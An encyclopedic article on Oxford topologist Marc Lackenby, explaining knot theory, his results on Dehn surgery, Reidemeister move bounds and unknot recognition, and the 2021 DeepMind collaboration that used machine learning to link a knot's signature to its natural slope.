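# Marc Lackenby: knot theorist and DeepMind collaborator

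## Career, prizes and the basics of knot theory

Marc Lackenby is Professor of Mathematics at the University of Oxford and a Tutorial Fellow of St Catherine's College. He works in topology, the study of which features of a shape survive bending and stretching without tearing, and most of his research concerns knots and three-dimensional spaces. People outside the field are most likely to know him for two results from 2021. In February he announced a faster method for deciding whether a tangled loop is really knotted; New Scientist reported it and the BBC World Service interviewed him, according to St Catherine's College's *Catz Fellow ties himself in unknots*. Later that year he co-wrote a paper in Nature, in which mathematicians and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used machine learning to find a new theorem about knots.

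### Education and posts

Lackenby began his mathematics degree at Cambridge in 1990 and stayed for a doctorate, which he finished in 1997 with a thesis titled "Dehn Surgery and Unknotting Operations". He held a research fellowship at Cambridge and spent a year as a postdoctoral Miller Research Fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1999 he moved to Oxford as a University Lecturer and joined St Catherine's College. He became a professor in 2006 and, according to his college biography, received a teaching award that year.

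Lackenby's doctoral supervisor was W. B. R. Lickorish, a Cambridge topologist who helped discover the HOMFLY polynomial, a widely used tool for telling knots apart. In 1962, Lickorish also proved that every closed orientable three-dimensional space can be made from ordinary space by Dehn surgery, the operation of cutting out tubes around some loops and gluing them back differently. In his thesis and first papers, Lackenby applied this operation to knots, studying when surgery undoes a knot and whether two different surgeries can give the same space. The Journal of the American Mathematical Society received one of these papers, *Dehn surgery on knots in 3-manifolds* (1997), in April 1996, before Lackenby had his doctorate.

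Lackenby's own page lists 62 papers published or accepted since 1996, and seven preprints. He edits Forum of Mathematics, Pi and Sigma and International Mathematics Research Notices. He was managing editor of the Journal of Topology, and an editor of the Journal of the London Mathematical Society and of Groups, Geometry and Dynamics. His 2019 Oxford public lecture, *Knotty Problems*, introduces knot theory and ends with questions that mathematicians had not yet answered.

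### Honours

The London Mathematical Society gave Lackenby a Whitehead Prize in 2003. The prize goes each year to mathematicians under 40 who live in the United Kingdom (University of St Andrews, *The Whitehead Prize of the London Mathematical Society*). The society cited his contributions to three-dimensional topology and to combinatorial group theory, the study of groups through generators and relations (London Mathematical Society, 2003). It called his results on Dehn surgery "unexpected" and singled out a way of estimating the volume of the space around certain knots. The citation ended with his then-new work on finite coverings. A finite covering of a space is a larger space that wraps around it a fixed number of times and looks the same close up, like a loop of thread wound three times round a reel.

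He worked on coverings for much of the following decade. From 2004 to 2009 he held an Advanced Research Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the British public funder for his subject. In 2006 he won a Philip Leverhulme Prize, worth £70,000. Times Higher Education said that year's prizes were for outstanding scholars whose work already had international recognition. In 2010 he was an invited speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the discipline's main gathering, held every four years. His paper for its proceedings is titled "Finite covering spaces of 3-manifolds".

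Lackenby's most recent honour on Oxford's list is a 2024 Frontiers of Science Award. The International Congress for Basic Science gives these awards for work from the past decade in 42 areas of mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, according to Michigan State University's *Two MSU mathematics faculty receive Frontiers of Science awards* (2025). Lackenby received his for a paper in the Annals of Mathematics, which proves that a drawing of an unknotted loop can always be untangled in a fairly modest number of simple steps. The University of Oxford (2024) said that the paper settled a longstanding open problem.

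### Knots and diagrams

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a knotted rope whose ends have been glued together so that the knot can't slide off. Two loops count as the same knot if a continuous motion carries one onto the other without cutting it or pushing one strand through another. A loop that can be moved into a round circle is the unknot. Several loops together, possibly entangled, make a link. Textbooks often build the loop from finitely many straight segments, which excludes loops with infinitely many smaller and smaller tangles.

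A knot diagram is the knot's shadow on a flat surface, with a small gap in the lower strand at each crossing, where one strand passes beneath another. The trefoil, the simplest true knot, has a diagram with three crossings, and the figure-eight knot has one with four. In both diagrams, the strand passes alternately over and under as it goes around the knot. The trefoil has left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images that cannot be moved into each other, whereas the figure-eight knot can be moved into its own mirror image.

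A single knot has endlessly many diagrams. In the 1920s Kurt Reidemeister proved that three local changes are enough to get from any diagram of a knot to any other:

1. Put a small twist into one strand, or take one out. The number of crossings changes by one.
2. Slide one strand over or under a neighbouring strand, or pull it back. The number of crossings changes by two.
3. Slide a strand that lies above (or below) two others across the point where those two cross. The number of crossings stays the same.

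The proof starts with a loop made of straight segments. Any motion of the loop breaks up into steps that replace one side of a triangle with the other two, while the rest of the loop stays clear of the triangle. The triangles can be cut small enough that each one, seen from above, overlaps only one corner of the loop, one passing strand or one crossing. Checking these few cases yields the three moves, which reduce a question about motion in space to one about pictures in the plane.

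### Telling knots apart

Reidemeister's theorem lets mathematicians show that two diagrams depict the same knot by finding moves that turn one into the other. Failing to find such moves does not prove that the knots are different, because the moves may still exist. To prove that two knots are different, mathematicians need an invariant, a number or other quantity that is the same for every diagram of a knot.

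The number of colourings is one of the easiest knot invariants, and Justin Roberts's Edinburgh lecture notes (1999) cover it well before the more powerful polynomials. A knot diagram consists of arcs, each running from one gap to the next. A colouring gives each arc one of three colours so that the three arcs meeting at any crossing are either all alike or all different. We can check that each Reidemeister move leaves the number of colourings unchanged. The first move adds a small twist, with a crossing where the same arc appears twice. Two of the three colours agree, so all three must, and the twist adds no new choices. The second move creates one new short arc, whose colour is forced by the rule, and the third takes a slightly longer check.

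A circle, the simplest diagram of the unknot, has one arc and so three colourings. The trefoil's usual diagram has three arcs, all of which meet at every crossing, so it has three colourings that use a single colour and six that use all three, making nine in total. Deforming a knot doesn't change its number of colourings, so the trefoil is not the unknot.

Counting colourings cannot distinguish the figure-eight knot from the circle, because each has only three. A finer method labels the arcs with the numbers 0 to 4 and requires the two lower arcs at each crossing to add up to twice the upper one, ignoring multiples of 5. The circle has 5 such labellings and the figure-eight knot has 25, so the figure-eight is knotted. Diagrams with different values of an invariant represent different knots, but matching values don't show that the knots are the same unless someone has proved that the invariant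 always tells different knots apart.

### Why a tangled diagram may be the unknot

A few hundred Reidemeister moves that add crossings will make a round circle look hopelessly tangled, but the loop is still the unknot because no move cuts it. The number of crossings in a diagram is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop is knotted.

Removing crossings whenever a move allows it untangles many diagrams of the unknot, but not all. One exception is a ten-crossing diagram nicknamed the Culprit, from which no move immediately removes a crossing. The number of crossings has to increase first, and one known way of untangling it passes through a diagram with twelve. Getting stuck in this way therefore doesn't show that a loop is knotted, since there may be a sequence of moves that untangles it after first adding crossings.

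Max Dehn posed the problem of recognising the unknot in 1910. Alan Turing discussed it in his last published paper, and Lackenby, in St Catherine's College's *Catz Fellow wins 2024 Frontiers of Science Award* (2024), interprets him as suspecting that no algorithm could solve it. The suspicion was reasonable, since no algorithm exists for the corresponding problem in higher dimensions. But Wolfgang Haken found an algorithm for loops in ordinary space in 1961.

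Another way to get an algorithm is to bound the number of Reidemeister moves needed to untangle a diagram of the unknot. If every n-crossing diagram of the unknot can be turned into a plain circle within some known number of moves, a computer can try every sequence up to that length, and if none ends in a plain circle, the loop is knotted. Hass and Lagarias proved in *The number of Reidemeister Moves Needed for Unknotting* that at most 2^(cn) moves are needed, where c is a fixed constant. This bound is exponential, so each extra crossing multiplies it by the same factor. The theorem for which Lackenby later received his 2024 award replaces it with a polynomial in n.

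### The space around a knot

Much of Lackenby's work concerns the complement of a knot, which is the space that remains when the knot is removed. The complement is a 3-manifold, a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point but may have a quite different overall shape. Similarly, in two dimensions, the surfaces of a ball and a ring doughnut both look flat up close but have different overall shapes. Cameron Gordon and John Luecke proved in 1989 that two knots with the same complement are the same knot, up to mirror image.

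Dehn surgery starts by removing a tube around a knot, which leaves a space whose boundary is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A solid doughnut can be glued back into that boundary in infinitely many ways, and a fraction p/q, called the slope, records which one is used. Sometimes the result is ordinary space again, but with something inside it changed. For example, if a knot L passes through an unknotted ring K, surgery on K with slope 1/q puts |q| full twists into the strands of L that run through the ring, as Lackenby explains in *Exceptional surgery curves in triangulated 3-manifolds* (2003). If two strands run through the ring in opposite directions, one full twist of the right handedness has the same effect as switching which strand is on top at a crossing. Such changes are the "unknotting operations" of his thesis title. *Band taut sutured manifolds* (2011), a later paper that builds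 on his method, traces the early results to one theorem, which relates surgery on a knot to the way the knot intersects certain surfaces in the surrounding space.

Knot complements also have geometry. In the late 1970s William Thurston showed that every knot falls into one of three families. Some, such as the trefoil, can lie on the surface of a doughnut. Others sit inside a knotted tube that follows a simpler knot. The rest are hyperbolic, meaning that their complements have a complete geometry of constant negative curvature. "Complete" means that no path runs off an edge after a finite distance. Negative curvature makes a circle's circumference grow faster with its radius. A circle of radius r has circumference 2πr on a flat plane but 2π sinh r on the hyperbolic plane, and the latter grows like e^r for large r.

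A theorem of George Mostow, which Gopal Prasad extended to spaces of this kind, implies that a knot complement can have only one such hyperbolic geometry. Lengths, angles and volumes are not usually topological invariants, because stretching changes them, but this uniqueness makes them invariants of a hyperbolic knot when they are measured in its complement.

The figure-eight knot is the standard example of a hyperbolic knot. Its complement splits into two identical regular tetrahedra whose corners lie infinitely far away. A hyperbolic tetrahedron with such corners, and with angles α, β and γ between its faces, has volume Λ(α) + Λ(β) + Λ(γ), where Λ(θ) is minus the integral of log |2 sin t| from 0 to θ. Here all the angles are π/3, so each tetrahedron has volume about 1.015 and the complement about 2.030. The volume is finite even though the complement extends infinitely far towards the missing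 knot.

That infinite end is the cusp, a tube around the knot whose cross-sections are tori. These shrink so fast towards the knot that the tube's volume is only half the area of its outer surface. Mathematicians fix the tube's size by expanding it until it first touches itself. Its outer surface is then a flat torus that can be cut open into a parallelogram. One side is the meridian, a loop that goes once around the knot like a ring on a finger, and the other is the longitude, which runs once along the knot without winding around it. For the figure-eight knot, the meridian has length 1 and the longitude 2√3, about 3.46, so the cusp has volume √3, about 85 per cent of the complement's volume.

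Most hyperbolic knots have a parallelogram that leans to one side, and the parallelogram of a knot's mirror image leans the other way. The figure-eight knot is its own mirror image, so its parallelogram cannot lean either way and must be a rectangle.

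## Results on surgery, volume and recognising the unknot

### Surgery and volume

Dehn surgery on a hyperbolic knot gives one space for each slope p/q. Thurston showed that only finitely many slopes, called exceptional, give a space that is not hyperbolic. Every hyperbolic knot has at least one, because slope 1/0 puts the tube back as it was and gives ordinary space.

A slope is a loop on the outer torus of the cusp, so it has a length. Mikhail Gromov and Thurston proved that every slope longer than 2π, about 6.28, gives a space with negative curvature. In "Word hyperbolic Dehn surgery" (2000), Lackenby lowered the threshold to 6 with a slightly weaker conclusion, that the group of loops in the new space is infinite and has the large-scale geometry of negative curvature. Ian Agol found the same threshold independently. A few years later, Grigori Perelman's proof of Thurston's geometrization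 conjecture implied that these spaces are hyperbolic.

The figure-eight knot illustrates the improvement. Its meridian has length 1 and its longitude 2√3, at right angles, so the slope p/q has length √(p² + 12q²). Only ten slopes have length 6 or less, namely 1/0 and the whole numbers from −4 to 4, and all ten are exceptional. The slopes 5 and −5 have length √37, about 6.08, so the new threshold shows that they are not exceptional, which the old one could not.

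Lackenby and Robert Meyerhoff proved in "The maximal number of exceptional Dehn surgeries" (2013) that a hyperbolic 3-manifold with one cusp, such as the complement of a hyperbolic knot, has at most ten exceptional slopes. Agol's earlier bound was 12. The proof relies on computer calculation, and Lackenby's publication list links to the C++ programs.

The volume estimate that the London Mathematical Society singled out in 2003 was published in 2004. It applies to alternating diagrams, in which each strand passes alternately over and under. The twist number t is the number of rows of crossings formed where two strands wind around each other. For a suitably tidied alternating diagram of a hyperbolic knot, Lackenby proved that the volume of the complement lies between v(t − 2)/2 and 16v(t − 1), where v ≈ 1.015 is the volume of the regular tetrahedron from the figure-eight knot's complement.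 Agol and Dylan Thurston reduced the 16 to 10 in an appendix. If such a diagram has two rows, the volume of the complement is therefore below 10.2, however many crossings each row contains.

### Haken's algorithm, NP and co-NP

Turing noted in his 1954 article "Solvable and Unsolvable Problems" (quoted in Oxford Mathematics, 2021) that nobody had a systematic method for telling whether two knots are the same. Haken's 1961 algorithm solved the special case of telling whether a knot is the unknot. It uses the fact that a loop is the unknot exactly when it is the edge of a disc that does not pass through itself.

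The algorithm looks for such a disc by first dividing the space around the knot into tetrahedra. Haken showed that if a disc exists, then one exists that meets each tetrahedron only in simple triangles and four-sided pieces. Each tetrahedron allows seven types of piece, so a list of whole numbers, counting the pieces of each type in each tetrahedron, describes the surface. The pieces have to match where two tetrahedra share a face, which gives a system of linear equations. Every solution is a sum of fundamental solutions, of which there are finitely many, and if the knot bounds a disc, one of the fundamental solutions describes such a disc. The algorithm lists and checks them all, but the list can be enormous.

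Computer scientists classify yes-or-no problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, which here is the number of crossings. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size (Cheng, Chlopecki and colleagues, 2026, *An elementary proof that linking problems are hard*). It is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding it may take very long. It is in co-NP if every "no" has such a certificate.

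Joel Hass, Jeffrey Lagarias and Nicholas Pippenger proved in 1999 that unknot recognition is in NP. Their certificate is Haken's disc, recorded as a list of how many pieces of each type it contains. The disc may have exponentially many pieces, but the list stays short because a number as large as 2^n has only about n binary digits.

### A polynomial number of Reidemeister moves

Hass and Lagarias got their bound of 2^(cn) Reidemeister moves, with c = 10^11, from the same disc. They slid the knot across it piece by piece, and the number of pieces can be exponential. A better choice of disc would not have helped much, because Hass, Jack Snoeyink and Thurston had found unknots made of 10j + 9 straight segments for which every disc built from flat triangles has at least 2^(j−1) triangles.

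*A polynomial upper bound on Reidemeister moves* (Lackenby, 2013) proved that (236n)^11 moves are enough to reduce any n-crossing diagram of the unknot to the trivial diagram, with no diagram along the way needing more than (7n)² crossings. The paper appeared in print in 2015 and later won him the Frontiers of Science Award. For ten crossings, the new bound is 2360^11, or about 10^37, while the old one is 2 to the power 10^12, which has about 300 billion digits. The true exponent is probably well below 11, but it can't be below 2, because Hass and Tahl Nowik found that some diagrams need at least n²/25 moves.

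The proof begins by redrawing the knot with only horizontal and vertical edges, so that the vertical edge is always on top at a crossing. Let m be the number of vertical edges, which is at most about 4n. Ivan Dynnikov had proved that three operations reduce any such diagram of the unknot to the simplest one:

- swap two neighbouring parallel edges, if their endpoints do not interleave;
- carry an outermost edge round to the opposite side of the diagram;
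- remove a short edge at a corner, which lowers m by one.

The number of edges never has to increase, even for the Culprit, whose number of crossings must increase before it can decrease.

Dynnikov's argument follows a disc whose boundary is the knot. The disc always has a local shape that determines the next operation, which lowers either m or the disc's complexity, the number of times the disc meets certain fixed lines. But the complexity may start at around 2^(7m²), so the process takes exponentially long if each operation lowers it by only one.

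Lackenby's idea was to reduce the complexity faster by using Haken's triangles and squares. The space around the knot is divided into m² tetrahedra, and a disc can use at most 5m² types of piece, so a disc with exponentially many pieces must consist largely of parallel sheets. An operation that simplifies one sheet also simplifies those parallel to it. If each operation removed a fraction 1/m² of the complexity, a complexity of 2^(7m²) would fall below one after about m² ln(2^(7m²)), or roughly 5m⁴, operations.

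Lackenby calls this hope "probably too optimistic", because most of the sheets may lie where no helpful shape occurs. The hardest part of the paper shows that, in that case, some multiple of the disc splits into a torus and a multiple of a simpler disc with the same edge, so starting from the simplest disc avoids the problem. The final count allows up to 10^19·m^8 generalised swaps, the operation that needs the most Reidemeister moves, and each swap takes at most 1.5m³ moves. Multiplying the two bounds gives the 11th power.

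A short sequence of moves is still hard to find. Even with two choices at each step, a ten-crossing diagram would have 2 to the power 10^37 sequences to try. A program can shorten the search by storing the diagrams it has already reached, but the number of possible diagrams is itself exponential. Oxford Mathematics pointed out in 2017 that the search takes exponential time despite the polynomial bound. The theorem did give a second proof that unknot recognition is in NP, with a much more elementary certificate in the form of a list of moves that a computer can carry out one by one.

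Lackenby has since extended the bound to other knots and links. His preprint *A polynomial upper bound on Reidemeister moves for each link type* (2026) shows that every link K has its own polynomial bound, computable from a diagram of K. Recognising any one fixed link is therefore in NP. A single polynomial that worked for all links would also put the general problem of deciding whether two diagrams show the same link in NP.

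### Certificates that a knot is knotted

A list of moves certifies that a loop is the unknot, but certifying that a loop is knotted requires a different kind of evidence. If such certificates always exist, unknot recognition is in co-NP as well as NP. It is then very unlikely to be among the hardest problems in NP, because that would make NP and co-NP equal, which few computer scientists believe. Factorising whole numbers, when phrased as a yes-or-no question, is another problem in both classes with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

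Agol announced in 2002 that short certificates of knottedness exist, but he never published a full proof. Lackenby's *The efficient certification of knottedness and Thurston norm* (2016), published in Advances in Mathematics in 2021, gave the first full proof that needs no extra assumption. The proof follows Agol's outline but shows something stronger, because the certificate establishes the knot's genus. The genus is the smallest number of handles in any two-sided surface whose edge is the knot, and it is 0 only for the unknot.

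The hard part is proving that no surface has fewer handles than a given one. David Gabai had found a way to do this by cutting the space along the surface, marking where the inward-facing and outward-facing sides meet on the new boundary, and continuing to cut until only balls remain, each with a single marked curve. If some further conditions hold along the way, the first surface has the smallest possible genus (number of handles).

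The sequence of cuts must also have a short description. A surface with exponentially many pieces cuts the space into exponentially many fragments, but nearly all of them are thin slabs between parallel sheets. An algorithm by Agol, Hass and Thurston works out how the slabs fit together without listing them, so Lackenby could remove them after every cut. Agol had planned to build a new set of tetrahedra each time. Lackenby instead thickened the corners, edges and faces of the original tetrahedra into "handles". Cutting along a surface automatically divides the handles into new ones, and he had already developed many of the necessary techniques.

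Greg Kuperberg had meanwhile found a different certificate, made of matrices. It assigns a matrix to each arc of a diagram, subject to one equation per crossing. For the unknot, any matrices that satisfy all the equations commute, meaning that AB = BA for every pair. Peter Kronheimer and Tomasz Mrowka had proved that every other knot allows 2×2 matrices of complex numbers that do not all commute. Kuperberg replaced the complex numbers with whole numbers modulo a prime p. A computer checks the certificate by multiplying out the equations and finding two matrices that do not commute. For the trefoil, p = 2 is enough, and the three matrices then correspond to the three colours in a colouring.

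The certificate is short only if p does not have too many digits. To guarantee this, Kuperberg had to assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where certain functions connected with prime numbers are zero. *3-manifold decision problems and Riemann hypotheses* (Baldwin and Sivek, 2026) showed that a much weaker assumption is enough, namely that the real part of every zero is below 1 by at least some fixed distance. OpenAI proved this for one family of functions in autumn 2026. Cureton and Thorner built on that proof to show it for the family that Kuperberg needs, with a distance of 1/32. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Kuperberg's theorem therefore now holds without an assumption.

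Agol had noticed the same consequence in October, and wrote on Mastodon that the matrix approach gives different information from Lackenby's (Ianagol, 2026). Baldwin and Sivek's argument also goes further than Lackenby's by giving the first unconditional proof that every space other than the three-dimensional sphere has a short certificate showing that it is not the sphere.

### The quasi-polynomial algorithm

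On 2 February 2021 Lackenby told a seminar at the University of California, Davis, that he had a quasi-polynomial time algorithm for recognising the unknot. For a diagram with n crossings, it takes n^(c log n) steps, where c is a constant. If c were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, a diagram with 1,000 crossings would take about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for an algorithm that takes 2^n steps. *Unknot recognition in quasi-polynomial time*, the abstract for a later talk by Lackenby, gives a larger bound of 2^(O((log n)³)), which still grows more slowly than any exponential.

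By August 2026 no full paper had followed: Lackenby's publication list offered only slides for the result. In November Cheng and colleagues still described it as something he had "claimed". But in July 2026 he released a preprint, written without AI, that gives a complete account of the basic method. Lackenby (2026), in *Incompressible surfaces, hierarchies and unknot recognition*, describes an algorithm that cuts up the space around the knot as follows:

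1. Find a surface that does not separate the space into two parts, and cut along it. Linear algebra produces one in polynomial time.
2. Draw lines on the boundary of the new space to record where the edges of the cut lie.
3. Repeat until no such surface is left. For a knot, what remains is a collection of balls with lines drawn on them.
4. Look for a "violating disc" inside a ball. Its edge crosses the lines at most three times, but on neither side does it enclose only a blank patch, a single arc or three lines meeting at a point.
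5. If there is no violating disc, the loop is knotted. If there is one, and its edge runs over none of the cuts, it is a disc bounded by the knot, so the loop is the unknot.
6. Otherwise, use the disc to simplify the last surface that its edge runs over, discard all later cuts, and continue from there.

The preprint's example is 5_2, one of the two knots with five crossings. Two rounds of cutting reduce the space around it to two balls. The lines on the balls have no violating disc, so 5_2 is knotted. The reader can check the lines in this example by eye. In general, a computer makes a graph with a dot for each region between the lines and edges between neighbouring regions. Apart from a few small cases, there is no violating disc if no two dots share more than one edge and removing any three dots leaves the rest connected. This test takes polynomial time.

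Haken's algorithm searches a huge list of surfaces, whereas this one can start from any non-separating surface and correct it later. The corrections may take a long time. The complexities of the surfaces are like digits on a counter. Simplifying one surface lowers its digit, but the digits after it may jump back to the maximum, as when 300 becomes 299. The counter always goes down, so the algorithm stops. Lackenby shows that it repeats any step at most (L + 1)(g + 2)^L times, where L is the greatest number of cuts and g is the greatest complexity of a surface. A refined version keeps L within a fixed multiple of the size of the input, but that is still far too many cuts for a fast algorithm, since L is in the exponent.

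*Unknot recognition in quasi-polynomial time*, Lackenby's 2021 slides, explains how he proposed to reduce both numbers. A generalisation of Herbert Seifert's classical method of building a surface from a diagram keeps g below a multiple of n². The Agol–Hass–Thurston algorithm again keeps the descriptions short. The main saving comes from cutting along many independent surfaces at once and treating them as a single digit. The more handles the boundary has, the more independent surfaces exist. If the number of handles grows exponentially over the rounds, about log n rounds are enough. Substituting L ≈ log n and g ≈ n² into the formula gives n^(O(log n)).

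Long, thin spaces could spoil this, because their boundary may stay small however often one cuts them. To measure progress, Lackenby uses a Heegaard splitting, a surface that divides a space into two simple halves. He looks for a "Cheeger region", a piece whose boundary has few handles compared with the parts of the splitting surface both inside and outside it. If the algorithm finds one, it can simplify the splitting; otherwise, the cutting ends after about log n rounds. The July preprint lacks this part of the argument. It says that the basic algorithm "seems amenable to possible speed-up" and leaves that to future work.

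### Is there a polynomial-time algorithm?

Thurston thought in 2011 that a polynomial-time method for recognising the unknot was entirely possible, and in late November 2026 Cheng and colleagues still listed the question as open. A proof that no such method exists would also show that P and NP are different, which was still an open problem on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Links* (De Paiva and Liu, 2026) gives a fast way to translate any diagram into a standard form made of twisted strands. A polynomial-time test for the unknot in that form would yield one for diagrams, but the paper does not supply the test.

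In practice, computers can already untangle very large diagrams. *Hard unknots are often easy from a different perspective* (2026) describes a program, ReAPR, that recognised all of about 2.6 million test diagrams of the unknot, including hundreds that earlier researchers had identified as very hard. The largest had 130,155 crossings. Existing programs ran out of time on 200 of the largest diagrams, which averaged about 111,000 crossings. These tests don't settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, because such an algorithm has to be fast on every diagram, including those of knotted loops, and ReAPR's test set contained only unknots.

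## The 2021 DeepMind collaboration: how it began and what it found

Lackenby's work with DeepMind grew out of a conversation between Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Both became fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, in 2018, and Williamson recalls in The Conversation's *Mathematical discoveries take intuition and creativity* that they met at the induction ceremony in London. During a coffee break they discussed whether deep learning could lead to discoveries in mathematics, as it had in the board game Go.

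They settled on knot theory as a testing ground because it has plenty of data, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Becomes a Mathematical Collaborator*. There are many millions of fairly simple knots, and existing software can compute many of their properties. Williamson, whose own field is representation theory (the study of symmetry through linear algebra), suggested that DeepMind ask Lackenby for a specific problem.

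Lackenby worked on the project with András Juhász, a fellow Oxford topologist whose research includes invariants related to four-dimensional spaces. They hoped to connect such invariants with hyperbolic ones, such as volume. Mathematicians had long speculated that the two kinds were related but had proved very little about it.

Researchers at DeepMind computed the data and trained the networks, while Lackenby and Juhász decided which patterns deserved attention and led the mathematics. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković et al., 2021) described the method in Nature, and *The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots* (Davies, Juhász et al., 2021) gave the full proofs. The Nature paper also contains Williamson's conjectured formula, from a parallel project, for computing certain polynomials in representation theory from graphs. If the formula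 always works, it would settle a 40-year-old conjecture.

### Searching the data

The two main data sets contained about 2.7 million knots. About 1.7 million came from a census of knots with up to 16 crossings, and the other million from random diagrams with 80 crossings. A random generator can produce the same knot twice, so the team discarded any knot whose invariants all matched those of an earlier one. For each knot, the program SnapPy computed measurements such as the volume of the complement and the shape of the cusp.

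The networks received only these lists of numbers, with no information about what they meant. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the numbers could as well have been sales records from McDonald's. Machine learning turned up many patterns, but Lackenby said that quite a few were already familiar, or known to be false in general, and he and Juhász "weeded out quite a lot".

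The team eventually chose to predict one invariant, the signature, from the hyperbolic ones. The signature is a whole number, which makes it easier to predict than a polynomial, and computers can calculate it even for large knots. They had also considered three newer four-dimensional invariants, but these were strongly correlated with the signature and harder to compute.

Mathematicians calculate a knot's signature from a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot. They choose a basic set of loops on the surface. For each pair of loops, they push the second slightly off the surface and count how many times the first winds around it. These counts form a matrix V. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of V + Vᵀ minus the number of negative ones, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-handed trefoil has a surface with two basic loops, for which V + Vᵀ has rows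 (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2. The left-handed trefoil is the mirror image of the right-handed one, and mirroring a knot reverses the sign of its signature, so its signature is 2. The figure-eight knot is its own mirror image, so its signature is 0.

The signature is tied to four dimensions because ordinary space, with one point added at infinity, is the boundary of a four-dimensional ball, much as a sphere is the boundary of a solid ball. A surface with the knot as its edge can have fewer handles if it is allowed to extend into the four-dimensional ball than if it must stay in ordinary space. The number of handles is still at least half the absolute value of the signature.

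### Saliency analysis

DeepMind trained a standard neural network, with three hidden layers of 300 units each, to choose a knot's signature from a list of possible values. Quanta Magazine put the number of geometric inputs at 30, while Davis, going by the Nature paper, counted about 12 invariants. On knots not used in training, the network was right 78 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 25 per cent. Its wrong answers were always off by exactly 2, the smallest error possible, because a knot's signature is always even.

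This accuracy suggested that a knot's geometry carries information about its signature, but it did not show how the two were related. The team therefore used saliency analysis, which measures how sensitive a network is to each of its inputs. If L is the network's error on a knot and xᵢ is one of the inputs, the derivative ∂L/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the error changes as xᵢ changes. Averaging its absolute value over all the knots gives a score for that input. Davies and colleagues trained the network ten times, with different random starting points and different divisions of the data, to see how much the scores varied.

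Three inputs stood out, and together they describe the parallelogram formed by cutting open the outer surface of the cusp. If the parallelogram is placed in the complex plane so that the longitude runs along the horizontal axis from 0 to a positive number λ, the meridian runs from 0 to a complex number μ. The three inputs were λ; the real part of μ, which measures how far the parallelogram leans; and the imaginary part of μ, which is its height. A high score does not prove that an input matters, so the team trained a second network on these three numbers alone, and it did as well as the first.

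### The natural slope

A plot of the signature against the real part of μ showed a clear relationship, but not a straight line. Lackenby and his co-authors found that a single combination of the three numbers straightened it out. They named this combination the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

The natural slope also has a geometric meaning. A straight path that leaves the meridian at right angles runs across the torus, along the knot, until it meets the meridian again. By then it has covered one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the natural slope. It need not be a whole number, because the path may return to a different point of the meridian. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, as for the figure-eight knot, the path follows the longitude and the natural slope is 0.

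For the twelve-crossing knot 12a52, λ is about 27.72 and μ about −1.28 + 0.51i, so the natural slope is about −18.6. The signature is −8, so twice the signature is −16. The six-crossing stevedore knot has natural slope 1.83 and signature 0. In the large data sets, too, the natural slope was usually close to twice the signature. A linear model with the natural slope as its only input predicted the signature with 78 per cent accuracy. The original network had done no better with all its inputs, so the natural slope seems to capture everything the network had learned.

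### A conjecture that failed

The team first conjectured that the gap between the two quantities is limited by the volume of the knot's complement. In symbols, with σ for the signature, there should be constants c₁ and c₂ such that every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Several large data sets supported the conjecture. In the abstract of his talk *The Signature and Natural Slope of Hyperbolic Knots*, Lackenby (2022) described it as "verified in millions of cases, and then eventually disproved".

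Counterexamples can be built by twisting a knot that has three strands running in the same direction through an unknotted ring, where the space around the knot and ring together is hyperbolic. Dehn surgery on the ring puts q full twists into the strands. Each twist makes the old longitude wind 3² = 9 more times around the knot, so q twists change the natural slope by about −9q. They change twice the signature by about −8q. The gap between these two quantities therefore grows by about 1 with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit however large q becomes. With enough twists, the gap exceeds c₁ vol(K) + c₂ for any choice of constants. Two strands would not have worked, because both quantities would then change by about −4q.

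Knots with many twists in three strands are too unusual to affect the statistics of a census or a random sample. The team found counterexamples by generating about 36,000 knots from repetitive braids, chosen to break the conjecture. In *Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures*, Lackenby (2023) later listed machine learning's tendency to ignore outliers among its limitations. This is a serious weakness in mathematics, where a single outlier can refute a conjecture.

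### The theorem and its proof

Lackenby and Juhász repaired the conjecture with another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius. A ball expanding around a point in the knot's complement may eventually bump into itself, which can't happen in ordinary space. Its radius at that moment is the injectivity radius at the point. The injectivity radius of the knot, inj(K), is the smallest such value outside the cusp. Points inside the cusp are excluded because the values there shrink to zero.

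A small injectivity radius means that the complement contains a very short loop that cannot be contracted to a point. The twisted knots have such loops. As the number of twists grows, surgery on the ring leaves behind a shorter and shorter closed loop, so the injectivity radius is small in just the cases that broke the first conjecture. The theorem states that there is a constant c such that every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

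|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

Davies, Juhász and colleagues proved it in four steps:

1. Divide the complement, apart from the cusp, into tetrahedra whose size is proportional to the injectivity radius. Each takes up a volume of roughly inj(K)³, so their number is at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³.
2. Let n be the even number closest to the natural slope. Draw a curve on the torus around the knot that covers one longitude minus n meridians. Build a surface with this curve as its edge, using at most one triangle or four-sided piece in each tetrahedron. The surface may be one-sided, like a Möbius strip.
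3. Apply a 1978 formula by Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland, which computes the signature of a knot from any such surface. It gives σ(K) as n/2 plus the signature of a matrix built from loops on the surface.
4. The surface has few pieces, so the matrix is small and its signature is too. Twice the signature of the knot is therefore close to n, which differs from the natural slope by at most 1.

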